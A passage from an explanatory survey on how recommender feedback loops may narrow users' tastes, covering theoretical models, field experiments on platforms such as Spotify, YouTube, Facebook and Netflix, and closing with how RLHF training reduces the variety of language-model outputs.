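To study the user by herself, Jiang and colleagues imagine a system that shows her one item forever. Her interest in it at step *t* is a number *μ*ₜ, positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it. When there are many items, ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ measures how far her interests have moved from where they began (it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Her interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

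lim sup ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ = ∞

so that the distance passes every limit at some time, though it may come back. They are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ = ∞

so that the distance passes every limit and eventually stays beyond it.

The first theorem gives a condition for weak degeneracy. Suppose there is a level *m* such that interest at or above *m* always has a chance of rising, and interest at or below *m* always has a chance of falling. In symbols, P(*μ*ₜ₊₁ > *μ*ₜ) > 0 whenever *μ*ₜ ≥ *m*, and P(*μ*ₜ₊₁ < *μ*ₜ) > 0 whenever *μ*ₜ ≤ *m*. Interest is weakly degenerate if these chances also vary smoothly with its level.

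The second theorem adds two conditions. No step is larger than a fixed size *c*, and the average step is above some *ε* > 0 when interest is high enough and below −*ε* when it is low enough. Then *μ*ₜ goes to +∞ or −∞, so the user's interest in the item or dislike of it grows without limit.

An interest that moved up or down on a coin toss, with no reinforcement, would satisfy the first theorem's conditions. So would an interest that satiates, as long as an unlikely run of clicks always remains possible, although a large swing could take extremely long to occur. Weak degeneracy is therefore not evidence of amplification. Strong degeneracy is better evidence, but it does not measure breadth. If a user's interest in every item kept rising by the same amount, the distance would grow without limit while her interests stayed as evenly spread as before.

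### Which recommenders narrow fastest

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and a recommender with 100 items. The recommender showed five items at each of 5,000 steps, and they averaged the results of 30 runs. The user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*μ*)), where *μ* is her interest in it. A click changes her interest by an amount δ, which differs from item to item, and a skip changes it by the same amount in the other direction. If δ is 0.01 and her interest is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, and each showing raises her interest by 0.0046 on average. At an interest of 3, she clicks 95% of the time, and the average rise is 0.009.

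The table lists the five recommenders they compared, from the fastest degeneration to the slowest.

| Recommender | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | The items with the highest δ |
| Oracle | The items that interest the user most at the moment, with no error |
| Thompson sampling | The items that come out highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each from past clicks |
| Upper confidence bound | Any item it has never shown, then those with the highest optimistic estimate |
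| Random | Any five items |

Under every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. The optimal oracle degenerated fastest and also gets the most clicks in the long run. An item with a δ of 0.01 can gain up to 50 units of interest if the system shows it at all 5,000 steps. Random recommendation shows each item about 250 times, for a gain of at most 2.5, so it slows the process but doesn't stop it.

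In the simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest, which is a kind of satiation. They write that interest in every item diverges, but their second theorem does not cover these items. The click-seeking recommenders ended up with items from the other half, where a click raises interest.

### Exploration and new items

In the simulation, adding a little random noise to the oracle's rankings made degeneration faster, even though exploration (showing items other than the apparent favourites) would seem an obvious way to counteract it. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing the items the user liked best at the start, and her interest in them may grow slowly.

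Suppose the system can show only one item at a time. The user's interest in item A is 0.9, with a δ of 0.001, and her interest in item B is 0.5, with a δ of 0.01. The oracle always shows A, and each showing raises her interest in A by about 0.0004. Each showing of B would raise her interest in B about six times as much. If noise makes the system show B a third of the time, her interest in B rises faster than her interest in A, and B eventually replaces A. Heavier noise slows degeneration again, because the system then shows any one item less often.

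A steady supply of new items works better. Suppose a designer wants to show no item to the same user more than ten times. If the system shows five items at each step, it needs one new item every two steps for as long as it runs. For any fixed cap to hold, the pool must grow at least linearly. If it grows more slowly, the average number of showings per item rises without limit.

Jiang and colleagues tested pools that started with 100 items and grew at different rates over 10,000 steps. When the pool grew in proportion to the square root of time, reaching 600 items, random recommendation stopped degenerating and the upper-confidence method almost stopped. Thompson sampling stopped only when the pool grew linearly, to about 50,000 items. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate because they kept recommending the same favourites however many other items were available.

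Whether adding new items works as a remedy depends on what counts as new. The model treats items as unrelated, so tiring of one cooking video, or becoming obsessed with it, doesn't affect a user's interest in the next. But if her interest in cooking itself grows, new cooking videos won't help.

### Growth and satiation in one equation

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues solve a simpler case without chance, in which each showing changes interest by a fixed rule:

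*μ*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*) *μ*ₜ + *b*

If *k* is above zero, interest moves exponentially away from the level −*b*/*k*, which makes that level a tipping point like the one in Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k* wherever it starts.

If *b* = 0 and each showing raises interest by 5%, interest doubles in about 14 steps and is more than 130 times its starting value after 100. If satiation also removes 8% of interest at each showing, the net change is −3%. Interest then halves about every 23 steps, and only 5% of it is left after 100, even though the reinforcement is as strong as before. The recommender can speed up or slow down either outcome by showing the item more or less often, but it can't change the sign of *k*, which is a property of the user.

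### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, gave the process its name. They objected that Jiang's model leaves out how real systems choose, and in particular how they infer from one cooking video that a user may like another. In their version, each item has a fixed list of features, *x*, such as genre and length. The system keeps an estimate, *u*, of how much the user values each feature. An item's score, *s*, is the sum of the products of the two, and the system predicts that she will like the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). It recommends the item with probability

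*f*(*x*) = e^(β*s*) / Σ e^(β*s*′)

where the sum runs over all the items. This rule is called a softmax, and β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. (It is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) With two items whose scores are 1 and 0, the first gets 62% of recommendations if β = 0.5 and 88% if β = 2. If the first score rises to 2, those shares become 73% and 98%.

The user's actual chance of liking an item differs from the prediction by a drift term:

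actual chance = predicted chance + γ × *a* × *r*(*s*), where *r*(*s*) = 2.33 *s* e^(−*s*²)

Here γ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and *a* is a scaling factor that keeps the result a valid probability. The table shows an example for a user with γ = 0.5.

| Score | Predicted chance of liking | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
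| 1 | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% |

The user's preference is always a little more extreme than the system's estimate of it. When the system raises its estimate to catch up, her preference becomes more extreme again. The gap is largest for moderate preferences and almost disappears for strong ones, on the assumption that people with firm opinions have little left to change.

The main proof asks whether the two can ever come to rest. A fixed point is an estimate that the system has no reason to revise. Because the drift always has the same sign as the score, the system's errors reinforce one another and can't cancel out. If the items' features are varied enough, the only fixed point is *u* = 0, a user with no preferences. From any other start, the average update is

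*u*ₜ₊₁ = (*I* + Σ *cₓ* *x* *x*ᵀ) *u*ₜ

where *I* leaves *u* unchanged and every *cₓ* is positive. The expression in brackets stretches *u* at every step, so the fixed point is unstable, and a user with the slightest preference moves away from it. When the features are also uncorrelated, every liked item's score rises and every disliked item's score falls.

Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast this growth is. The preference never stops strengthening, but the simplest case, with one item, one feature, full-size updates and γ = 0.5, suggests that the growth becomes too slow to notice after the first few dozen steps. A score that starts at 0.1 reaches 1.3 in ten steps, 2 in almost 60, and 3 in about 8,000.

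The simulations used 100,000 artificial items as well as real ratings of films and songs. In every dataset, *u* grew and recommendations concentrated on the items that had looked best at the start. A higher β concentrated recommendations faster, but with the artificial items it also made *u* grow more slowly, so narrower exposure does not always come with stronger preferences. When the system learned from 30 individual reactions at a time instead of exact averages, the concentration was weaker and depended heavily on the starting point.

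### Slower updates and an experiment at Facebook

Kalimeris and colleagues also simulated ways to limit the loop, using a user drawn to a kind of problematic content that made up 1% of items. When they removed nine-tenths of this content, its share of her recommendations still rose. This happened because each ordinary item she liked that resembled the content raised the scores of similar items, including the problematic ones that remained.

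Slower updates had a larger effect. In one version, the system revised its estimate at full size for 20 steps, half size for the next 20, a third for the next 20, and so on, which over 200 steps adds up to about 59 full-size updates. Both the growth of preferences and the concentration of recommendations fell. But the instability proof holds for any size of update, so slower updates only delay the narrowing and do not move a user back towards her earlier breadth.

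The researchers then ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They chose users for whom more than 25% of the videos shown over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which the site's rules allowed. For three weeks, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw progressively fewer of these videos than the control group. Their likes, comments and other interactions with all content rose by up to 2%.

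This is good evidence that the company could reduce such exposure without losing engagement. It is weak evidence about amplified preferences, because the researchers measured what people saw and how often they reacted, not what they wanted. Lower scores would reduce exposure whether or not anyone's taste had changed. The extra interactions could also have occurred without amplification, if the recommender had overestimated how much these users liked borderline videos and they responded better to other things. To test for a change in taste, the researchers could have restored the old scores for some of the treated users and checked whether they still chose the same videos. The experiment also did not test slower updates, because the researchers could not change those settings in a live system.

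### A runaway assumed in advance

Both theories assume that taste drifts in the direction it already points. Under Jiang's second theorem, if strong interests tend to get stronger and strong dislikes tend to deepen, they do so forever. In Kalimeris's model, the drift fades for strong preferences but never reverses, so users never tire of anything. If the drift function had the opposite sign and the updates were not too large, then by the same algebra *u* would shrink at every step and the user would drift towards indifference.

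If users do drift this way, the proofs show that accurate prediction speeds up the narrowing, that a little exploration may speed it up further, and that removing most of the offending content may not be enough. The proofs are not evidence that recommenders amplify anyone's preferences, because finding out whether users do drift this way requires evidence about people, which a model can't provide.

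A small change to the assumptions removes the runaway. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) kept Jiang's model but let the user occasionally lose interest in an item, because she has had enough of it or something else has come up, after which her interest restarts at a random level. These restarts limited the loop even with a fixed pool of items, whereas random noise equally likely to raise or lower interest did not stop it. With an average step of 0.005, a restart every 100 steps or so keeps average interest below about 0.5, and one every 1,000 steps keeps it below about 5. Nobody has measured how often real users' interest restarts, so the size of the limit is unknown.

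### Models in which taste is bounded

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, kept the reinforcing drift but fixed the total strength of a user's taste, so moving towards one thing means moving away from others. They represent the user's taste and each item as arrows of length 1, with an affinity between them of 1 for a perfect match and 0 for indifference. An item the user likes turns her arrow towards it, and one she dislikes turns it away.

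Preferences in this model can't grow without limit, but they still narrow. If the system keeps showing one item that the user mildly likes, her taste converges on it. With a step size of 0.1, an affinity of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It also makes the user almost trivial to please, because the system can pick nearly any item she doesn't dislike and repeat it until she loves it. High ratings would then be poor evidence that the system had found what she originally wanted.

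They also show how a recommender could hold a user's taste near its starting point. Suppose her taste lies midway between two similar items. Showing her only the closest match pulls her taste towards it, but choosing between the two at random with equal probability keeps it in the middle. The guarantee requires that she becomes less impressionable over time, that the system knows her original taste, and that the right mix of items exists. It does not cover two items with nothing in common. The method would also preserve a narrow taste if she started with one.

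*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a user whose taste moves towards whatever the system shows her, whether or not she likes it. The pull weakens as her taste approaches the item, so her taste always ends up within the range of what is on offer. If the system favours high-scoring items only weakly, every user's taste settles at the same point, whatever she liked at the start. Above a threshold strength, there are several such points, and her initial taste helps determine which one she reaches. In an example with three items, users with different starting tastes converged when the strength was 7 and separated when it was 8.

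Exploration can broaden each user's taste while reducing variety across users. Recommending everything equally leaves all users with the same balanced taste, whereas heavy exploitation sorts them into groups, each attached to a particular item.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) adds a pull back to an inherent taste that the user never loses. If the items' influence is small enough, her taste has a single resting point. With the values used in the paper's simulations, a user who watched only harmless films would settle at a mix of 23% her inherent taste and 77% the average of what she watched. The system never recommends harmful films, but users can find them elsewhere, and its recommendations affect how much they want to. In a simulation with action films, a recommender that planned for changes in taste led to harmful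 choices 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.1% for one that treated taste as fixed, and got slightly more clicks.

The inherent taste plays the same role as the fixed outside influence in the two-option model, and it is just as much an assumption. If years of recommendations slowly changed the inherent taste as well, the resting point would move with it.

More detailed simulations also show limits to some effects, but not all. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the variety of what each simulated user consumed kept falling as the loop went on, however much users relied on the recommender. The concentration of consumption across all users rose more and more slowly and appeared to be levelling off.

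The user's patience may limit how much exploration is useful. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a saturation point beyond which more unfamiliar material no longer benefits the user and may reduce her engagement. That point differs from person to person, so the amount of unfamiliar material that keeps one user's interests broad could drive another away from the service.

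## What recommender systems did to real users, measured up to 2026

A study that could show whether real users' tastes drift as the theory of preference amplification assumes would need three things:

- A comparison group with no recommender, or with one that the company has frozen, because people's choices may narrow anyway as they learn what they like.
- Enough time. Suppose that a preference in the two-option model strengthens itself by 1% a week, with no outside influence. A 55/45 split would reach only 55.4% after 60 days, but over 93% after five years.
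- A measure of taste that is separate from exposure, such as what people pick once everything else is equally easy to find again.

None of the studies described here has all three.

### Film ratings on MovieLens

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* that personalized search results and feeds cut people off from unfamiliar material. Tien Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested the idea in *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014). According to Communications of the ACM, they used 17 years of records from MovieLens, the university's film recommendation site.

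According to a summary by Nguyen (2014), the researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn a newcomer's taste. They also dropped ratings from the next three months, when people may rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used detailed content tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. One group of users had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the other group had taken none.

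In a study of MovieLens, the recommended films became more alike over time, and so did the films that users rated. But the range of films narrowed less for users who took recommendations than for those who ignored them. Without that comparison, the study would have looked like clear evidence of a filter bubble.

But the users sorted themselves into these groups. People who try recommended films may be more adventurous to begin with, so the study can't show that the recommendations kept their viewing broader.

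*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) uses a model to explain how viewers could also narrow their viewing on their own, without any change in taste. A viewer doesn't know how much she will enjoy a film until she has seen it, but she learns something about similar films from each one she watches. In the paper's example, she starts out expecting every film to be worth 0, with a variance of 1. If the first turns out to be worth 0.5, she then expects 0.25 from a similar film and 0.125 from a less similar one, so she picks the similar film.

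She is also more certain about the similar film, with a variance of 0.75 in her estimate compared with 0.94 for the less similar one. A cautious viewer subtracts γ/2 times the variance from her estimate, where γ is her aversion to risk. With γ = 2, she chooses a similar film even after a bad first film worth −0.5, because the similar film scores −0.25 − 0.75 = −1.00 and the less similar one scores −0.125 − 0.94 = −1.06.

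A recommendation tells a viewer something about unfamiliar films, which makes them less risky to choose. Nguyen gave a similar explanation to Communications of the ACM, saying that a film takes two or three hours and people are more willing to risk that time on something new if the system predicts with high confidence that they will like it. In Aridor and colleagues' model, recommendations make each viewer's choices more varied but also more similar to other viewers' choices.

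### Podcasts on Spotify

Individual diversity is the variety in what one person consumes, and aggregate diversity is the variety across a population. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose four people each listen to a different podcast, and a recommender then leads all four to split their time equally between the same two. Each person's effective number of podcasts rises from 1 to 2, while the population's falls from 4 to 2.

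Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the reverse in a randomized experiment. The experiment covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, their home screens included a row of ten podcasts to try. For about half the users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on the music they listened to. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

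Personalization increased podcast streams by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they heard was 11.5% lower, which reduced the effective number of categories from about 1.9 to 1.7. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another. Most of these changes came from the home screen, where the personalized row appeared.

| Effect of personalization | Podcasts started from the home screen | Podcasts started elsewhere in the app |
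|---|---|---|
| Streams per user | +56% | +10% |
| Entropy of each listener's categories | −18% | −3% |
| Difference between listeners | +14% | No significant change |

The entropy figures cover only people who listened to something, and personalization led more people to listen, so the listeners with and without it were not quite alike. Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either case and still found that entropy fell. A problem that is harder to remove is that they divided each stream among the podcast's category tags, so a person who played one podcast with four tags appeared to have heard four categories. Some of the measured narrowing could be due only to the personalized podcasts having fewer tags.

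The experiment also had no feedback loop. Spotify computed the recommendations beforehand, did not update them, and hid the row once a user had played or followed any podcast. The results therefore show what happens when a system acts once on an estimate of someone's taste.

Afterwards, Spotify briefly removed the row for everyone, and the differences between the groups quickly shrank or disappeared. Two weeks of narrower listening had apparently left little lasting preference for it. Comparisons after late May are less informative because Spotify then gave all users the personalized version.

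Holtz and colleagues cite two other field experiments with conflicting results. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or increased it, while reducing aggregate diversity. Claussen and colleagues (2019) found that personalizing a news site narrowed what each person read, even in the sections that were the same for everyone. The studies used different algorithms and measures. Lee and Hosanagar counted products, whereas Holtz and colleagues counted categories.

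### Bots and people on YouTube

Critics of YouTube made the stronger claim that its recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. Researchers often tested this with bots, automated accounts that watch videos and follow the recommendations. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2022) ran 100,000 bots and found that the recommendations became more partisan and radical as the bots followed them, especially for bots with a right-wing viewing history.

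Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing records of about 300,000 Americans and found that extreme videos did not become more common late in long viewing sessions. Annie Chen and colleagues (2022) found that viewers mostly reached such videos through subscriptions and links from other websites.

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, asked how both findings could be true. They simulated 600 users across the political spectrum and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The extreme videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. At each step, the recommender suggested 20 videos the user had not seen, based on what the ten most similar users had watched.

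When simulated users picked at random from the suggestions, as a bot might, extreme videos became more common. For users who started with one far-right video, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked by their own tastes, those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme videos. On average, users watched fewer extreme videos than they would have chosen from the full catalogue without a recommender.

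Users' own tastes help keep their recommendations from becoming extreme. Each time a user passes over an extreme video for something else, her viewing history becomes less like those of people who watch such videos, and the recommender is less likely to suggest another. A bot that watches whatever is recommended provides no such correction.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation offers only a possible explanation, and they tried only one set of parameters. They also assumed that tastes never change, so the model can't show whether recommendations change them. The pull towards what a user already likes doesn't help someone whose tastes are already narrow.

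Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) later combined bots with real viewing histories. Several bots first watched the same videos as a real person. One then kept copying that person, while the others followed only the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the person chose, and the gap was largest for heavy viewers of partisan material. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, though the home page took longer. This suggests that people's own choices accounted for much of their partisan viewing, but because bots have no tastes, the study could not test whether recommendations change people's tastes.

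Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) measured people's opinions directly in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They used a site resembling YouTube and randomly varied whether its recommendations were politically balanced or slanted. The slant had little effect on participants' views about policy, but the exposure was brief, so the experiments don't rule out a slower effect.

### Turning feed algorithms off and on

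Experiments on social media have lasted longer. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which suggests the algorithm had been narrowing their exposure. Their political attitudes did not change measurably.

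In a seven-week experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some issues, but users who switched the other way did not become less so. People had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

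Any study that tests an algorithm's effects by removing it has this problem. If Facebook's feed algorithm had changed people's attitudes or the accounts they followed years earlier, three months without it might not reverse the change. The X experiment is still not evidence of narrowing, since people can change their opinions without caring about fewer things. It also found no significant effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

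### Netflix's frozen recommender

Netflix periodically keeps a small fraction of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender to measure how much the newer versions help. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the project, analysed one such test in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). The test covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other group received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The engineers changed the models, the training data and the weight given to different user actions, but they did not design any of the changes to favour more or less popular titles.

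The improvements shifted both recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles, while the share of the less popular half of the catalogue barely changed. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share, which gives 1 if everyone watches the same title and 0.25 if four titles share the audience equally. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%.

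Aridor and colleagues explain this by how much data each title generates. When a recommender has too little data to predict who would like a less popular title, it tends to recommend a hit instead. A better model needs less data to find the right audience, so it recommends hits less often. Titles in the bottom half still have too little data, or too few potential fans, for a better model to make much difference.

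These results are about concentration across titles and don't show whether individual viewers' interests narrowed or broadened. For example, subscribers might all watch the same hit crime dramas and comedies. If half of them switched to a range of lesser-known crime dramas and the other half to a range of lesser-known comedies, concentration across titles would fall even though every viewer's interests had narrowed.

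The paper's closest measure of individual breadth is the number of different titles each person played, which rose by 1.2%. But ten crime dramas count the same as five dramas and five documentaries. Both groups had personalized recommendations throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of two months of improvements and could not detect any narrowing that affected both groups equally.

### Snapshots and change over time

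If people who rely heavily on a recommender have more varied consumption than people who don't, that alone doesn't show that the feedback loop broadens them. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) drew that conclusion about simulated Amazon shoppers. Largely the same team revised it four months later in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*.

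The newer paper simulated two years of purchases and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. The simulated users took 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of their choices from the recommender, which retrained every month. Individual diversity fell over the two years at every level of reliance, but it generally ended higher when users relied more on the recommender, especially on Last.fm.

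For example, the average user's effective number of products might fall from 10 to 6 without a recommender and from 14 to 9 with one. A comparison made only at the end would show that users with a recommender had three more, but not that both groups had narrowed.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* calls the apparent broadening illusory, but whether it is depends on the question being asked. Showing whether people narrow requires following them over time, but the recommender's contribution has to be measured by comparing groups that use it to different degrees, as the snapshot does. Users who took no recommendations also narrowed, so the recommender can't have caused all of the decline. MovieLens users showed a similar pattern.

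The simulated users narrowed without a recommender partly because of how the researchers selected the options for their independent choices. The researchers drew 40% of the options from the items a user had already consumed most often and another 40% from items popular with everyone, which built in repetition.

The measure of diversity is also questionable. The paper applies the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, only to items a person has already consumed. Someone who has bought two products six times each scores 0, the most diverse result possible. If she then buys a third product once, her score rises to 0.26 and she counts as less diverse, although her effective number of products has risen from 2 to about 2.5. Some of the reported decline in diversity could therefore come from people trying new things.

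### A sleep reminder that increased viewing

Part of the loop operates on real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random group of users, it gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

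The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by about 15% in the boosted group and overall use by about 2%. Use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and had little data to correct this because it rarely showed them any. Those users' responses to the reminder provided that data, and the feed began to include more celebrity content.

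On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender's estimate of them improved. The viewing records would look much the same if the users had instead grown fonder of celebrities by seeing more of them. So the experiment does not show whether exposure changes taste, though it is good evidence that users' behaviour changes what they are shown later.

The effect is surprisingly large for one reminder video of under 30 seconds. In the analysed sample, 18% of the boosted group and 2% of the control group received a reminder. If the whole effect came through the additional 16%, their late-night use rose by about 90% of the average user's late-night use. These people were already up at night, so the increase relative to their own usual viewing would be smaller, but still large.

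### Why the measured effects are small

The field studies found clear changes in what people saw and did, but little sign of tastes that kept strengthening. This may be because the theory leaves out things that stop real people's tastes from running away, most obviously boredom. Komal Kapoor and colleagues (2015) analysed records of repeated consumption and found that people moved on from familiar items when bored and came back to them later. This resembles the restarts in Khritankov and Pilkevich's model, which are enough to limit the loop. But someone who tires of one song may move on to another just like it, so boredom with single items doesn't guarantee broad tastes.

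People also have other sources of information. Eytan Bakshy, a Facebook researcher, told Communications of the ACM that the variety people see on Facebook depends on how varied their friends are, and that much of their information comes from acquaintances, who tend to be less like them. He attributed any remaining filtering to users' limited time and attention. Limited time caps how much of anything a person can watch, but it doesn't keep her interests broad, since she could spend her only free hour on the same thing every day.

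The experiments may also have been too short. Most lasted between two weeks and three months, and a loop that strengthened preferences by 1% a week would have gone unnoticed in all of them. The MovieLens study covered a much longer period but had no random assignment. The Spotify effects faded quickly, which is some evidence against a slow build-up, but that experiment had no loop, so it was a weak test.

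A third possibility is that platforms already counteract narrowing. They have a commercial reason to, since a study of Spotify listeners by Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that those with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so later audits tested a system the company had already changed. Facebook has tested a similar reduction. Small effects on these platforms are therefore weak evidence about a recommender that maximizes clicks without such limits.

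The case for restoring forces is strongest for material that people never much wanted, such as extreme political videos, and weaker for things they already like, where their own choices and the recommender push in the same direction. A better test would give one group a normal feed and another a non-personalized feed for several years, then give both the same varied feed for a few months. If the normal-feed group still chose from a narrower range at the end, its members' tastes would probably have narrowed too.

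## Loss of variety in language models trained on human preferences, from 2022

A recommender chooses among things that other people have made. A language model writes its own material, and since 2022 companies have trained most of their chatbots on people's judgements of it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and can continue a prompt in many different ways. Developers normally train it first on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then takes three steps, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set out as follows:

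1. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fit it so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 means 73%.
3. The language model writes answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to raise the average score minus a KL penalty, which is β times the model's divergence from the reference model.

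The trained model is usually more helpful, but its answers vary less. In the extreme case, mode collapse, it gives nearly the same answer every time. (A mode is a peak in a probability distribution.)

### A post about mode collapse, and its correction

Many alignment researchers first heard of the problem in 2022, from a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which the company had trained to follow instructions. When the post's author asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave varied answers, while text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the author rewrote part of an answer and let text-davinci-002 continue, the text often returned to its original ending, sometimes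 word for word.

The post's original title attributed the mode collapse to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* then reported that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored seven out of seven. For months, the author had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom objected.

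Training a model only on top-rated outputs can make its answers less varied, even without reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often, and raters give full marks to 30% of one kind and 10% of the other. The first kind then makes up 75% of the new training data. RLHF may also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. According to a comment on the correction, the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike said that the rated outputs came mostly from previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies.

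A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model. In some cases, RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models. But RLHF can cause collapse when developers apply too much of it. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, recalled a model that researchers there had accidentally over-trained to write positive text. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended up at a wedding party.

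*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was the first controlled comparison of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of input better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their outputs were less varied. On summaries, variety fell both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the differences in variety on instruction following were too small to matter.

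### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

The third step of RLHF has an exact best solution. Take a question with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability *q*, and the trained model gives it with probability *p*. Training then tries to maximize

*p* *r*_A + (1 − *p*) *r*_B − β [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

The first two terms are the average score, and the bracket is the KL divergence. At the maximum, a small change in *p* makes no difference, which gives

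*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

With more answers, the best probability for each answer is still proportional to its probability in the reference model times e^(*r*/β).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. A reward model that fits their choices has e^(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 60/40 = 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the result when the reference model gives the two answers equal probability.

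| β | Odds on A | Share of A | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 1.85 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | almost 100% | 1.00 |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, if 80% of raters prefer one answer, the model gives the other about one time in a million. At β = 0.01, a 51–49 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the model's answers.

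This is peak selection, as with the firm and its blue boxes. The best solution depends on the reference model, the scores and β, which stay fixed during training, so longer training can't change it. A loop would need a further step, such as developers using the narrowed model as the next reference model and training again.

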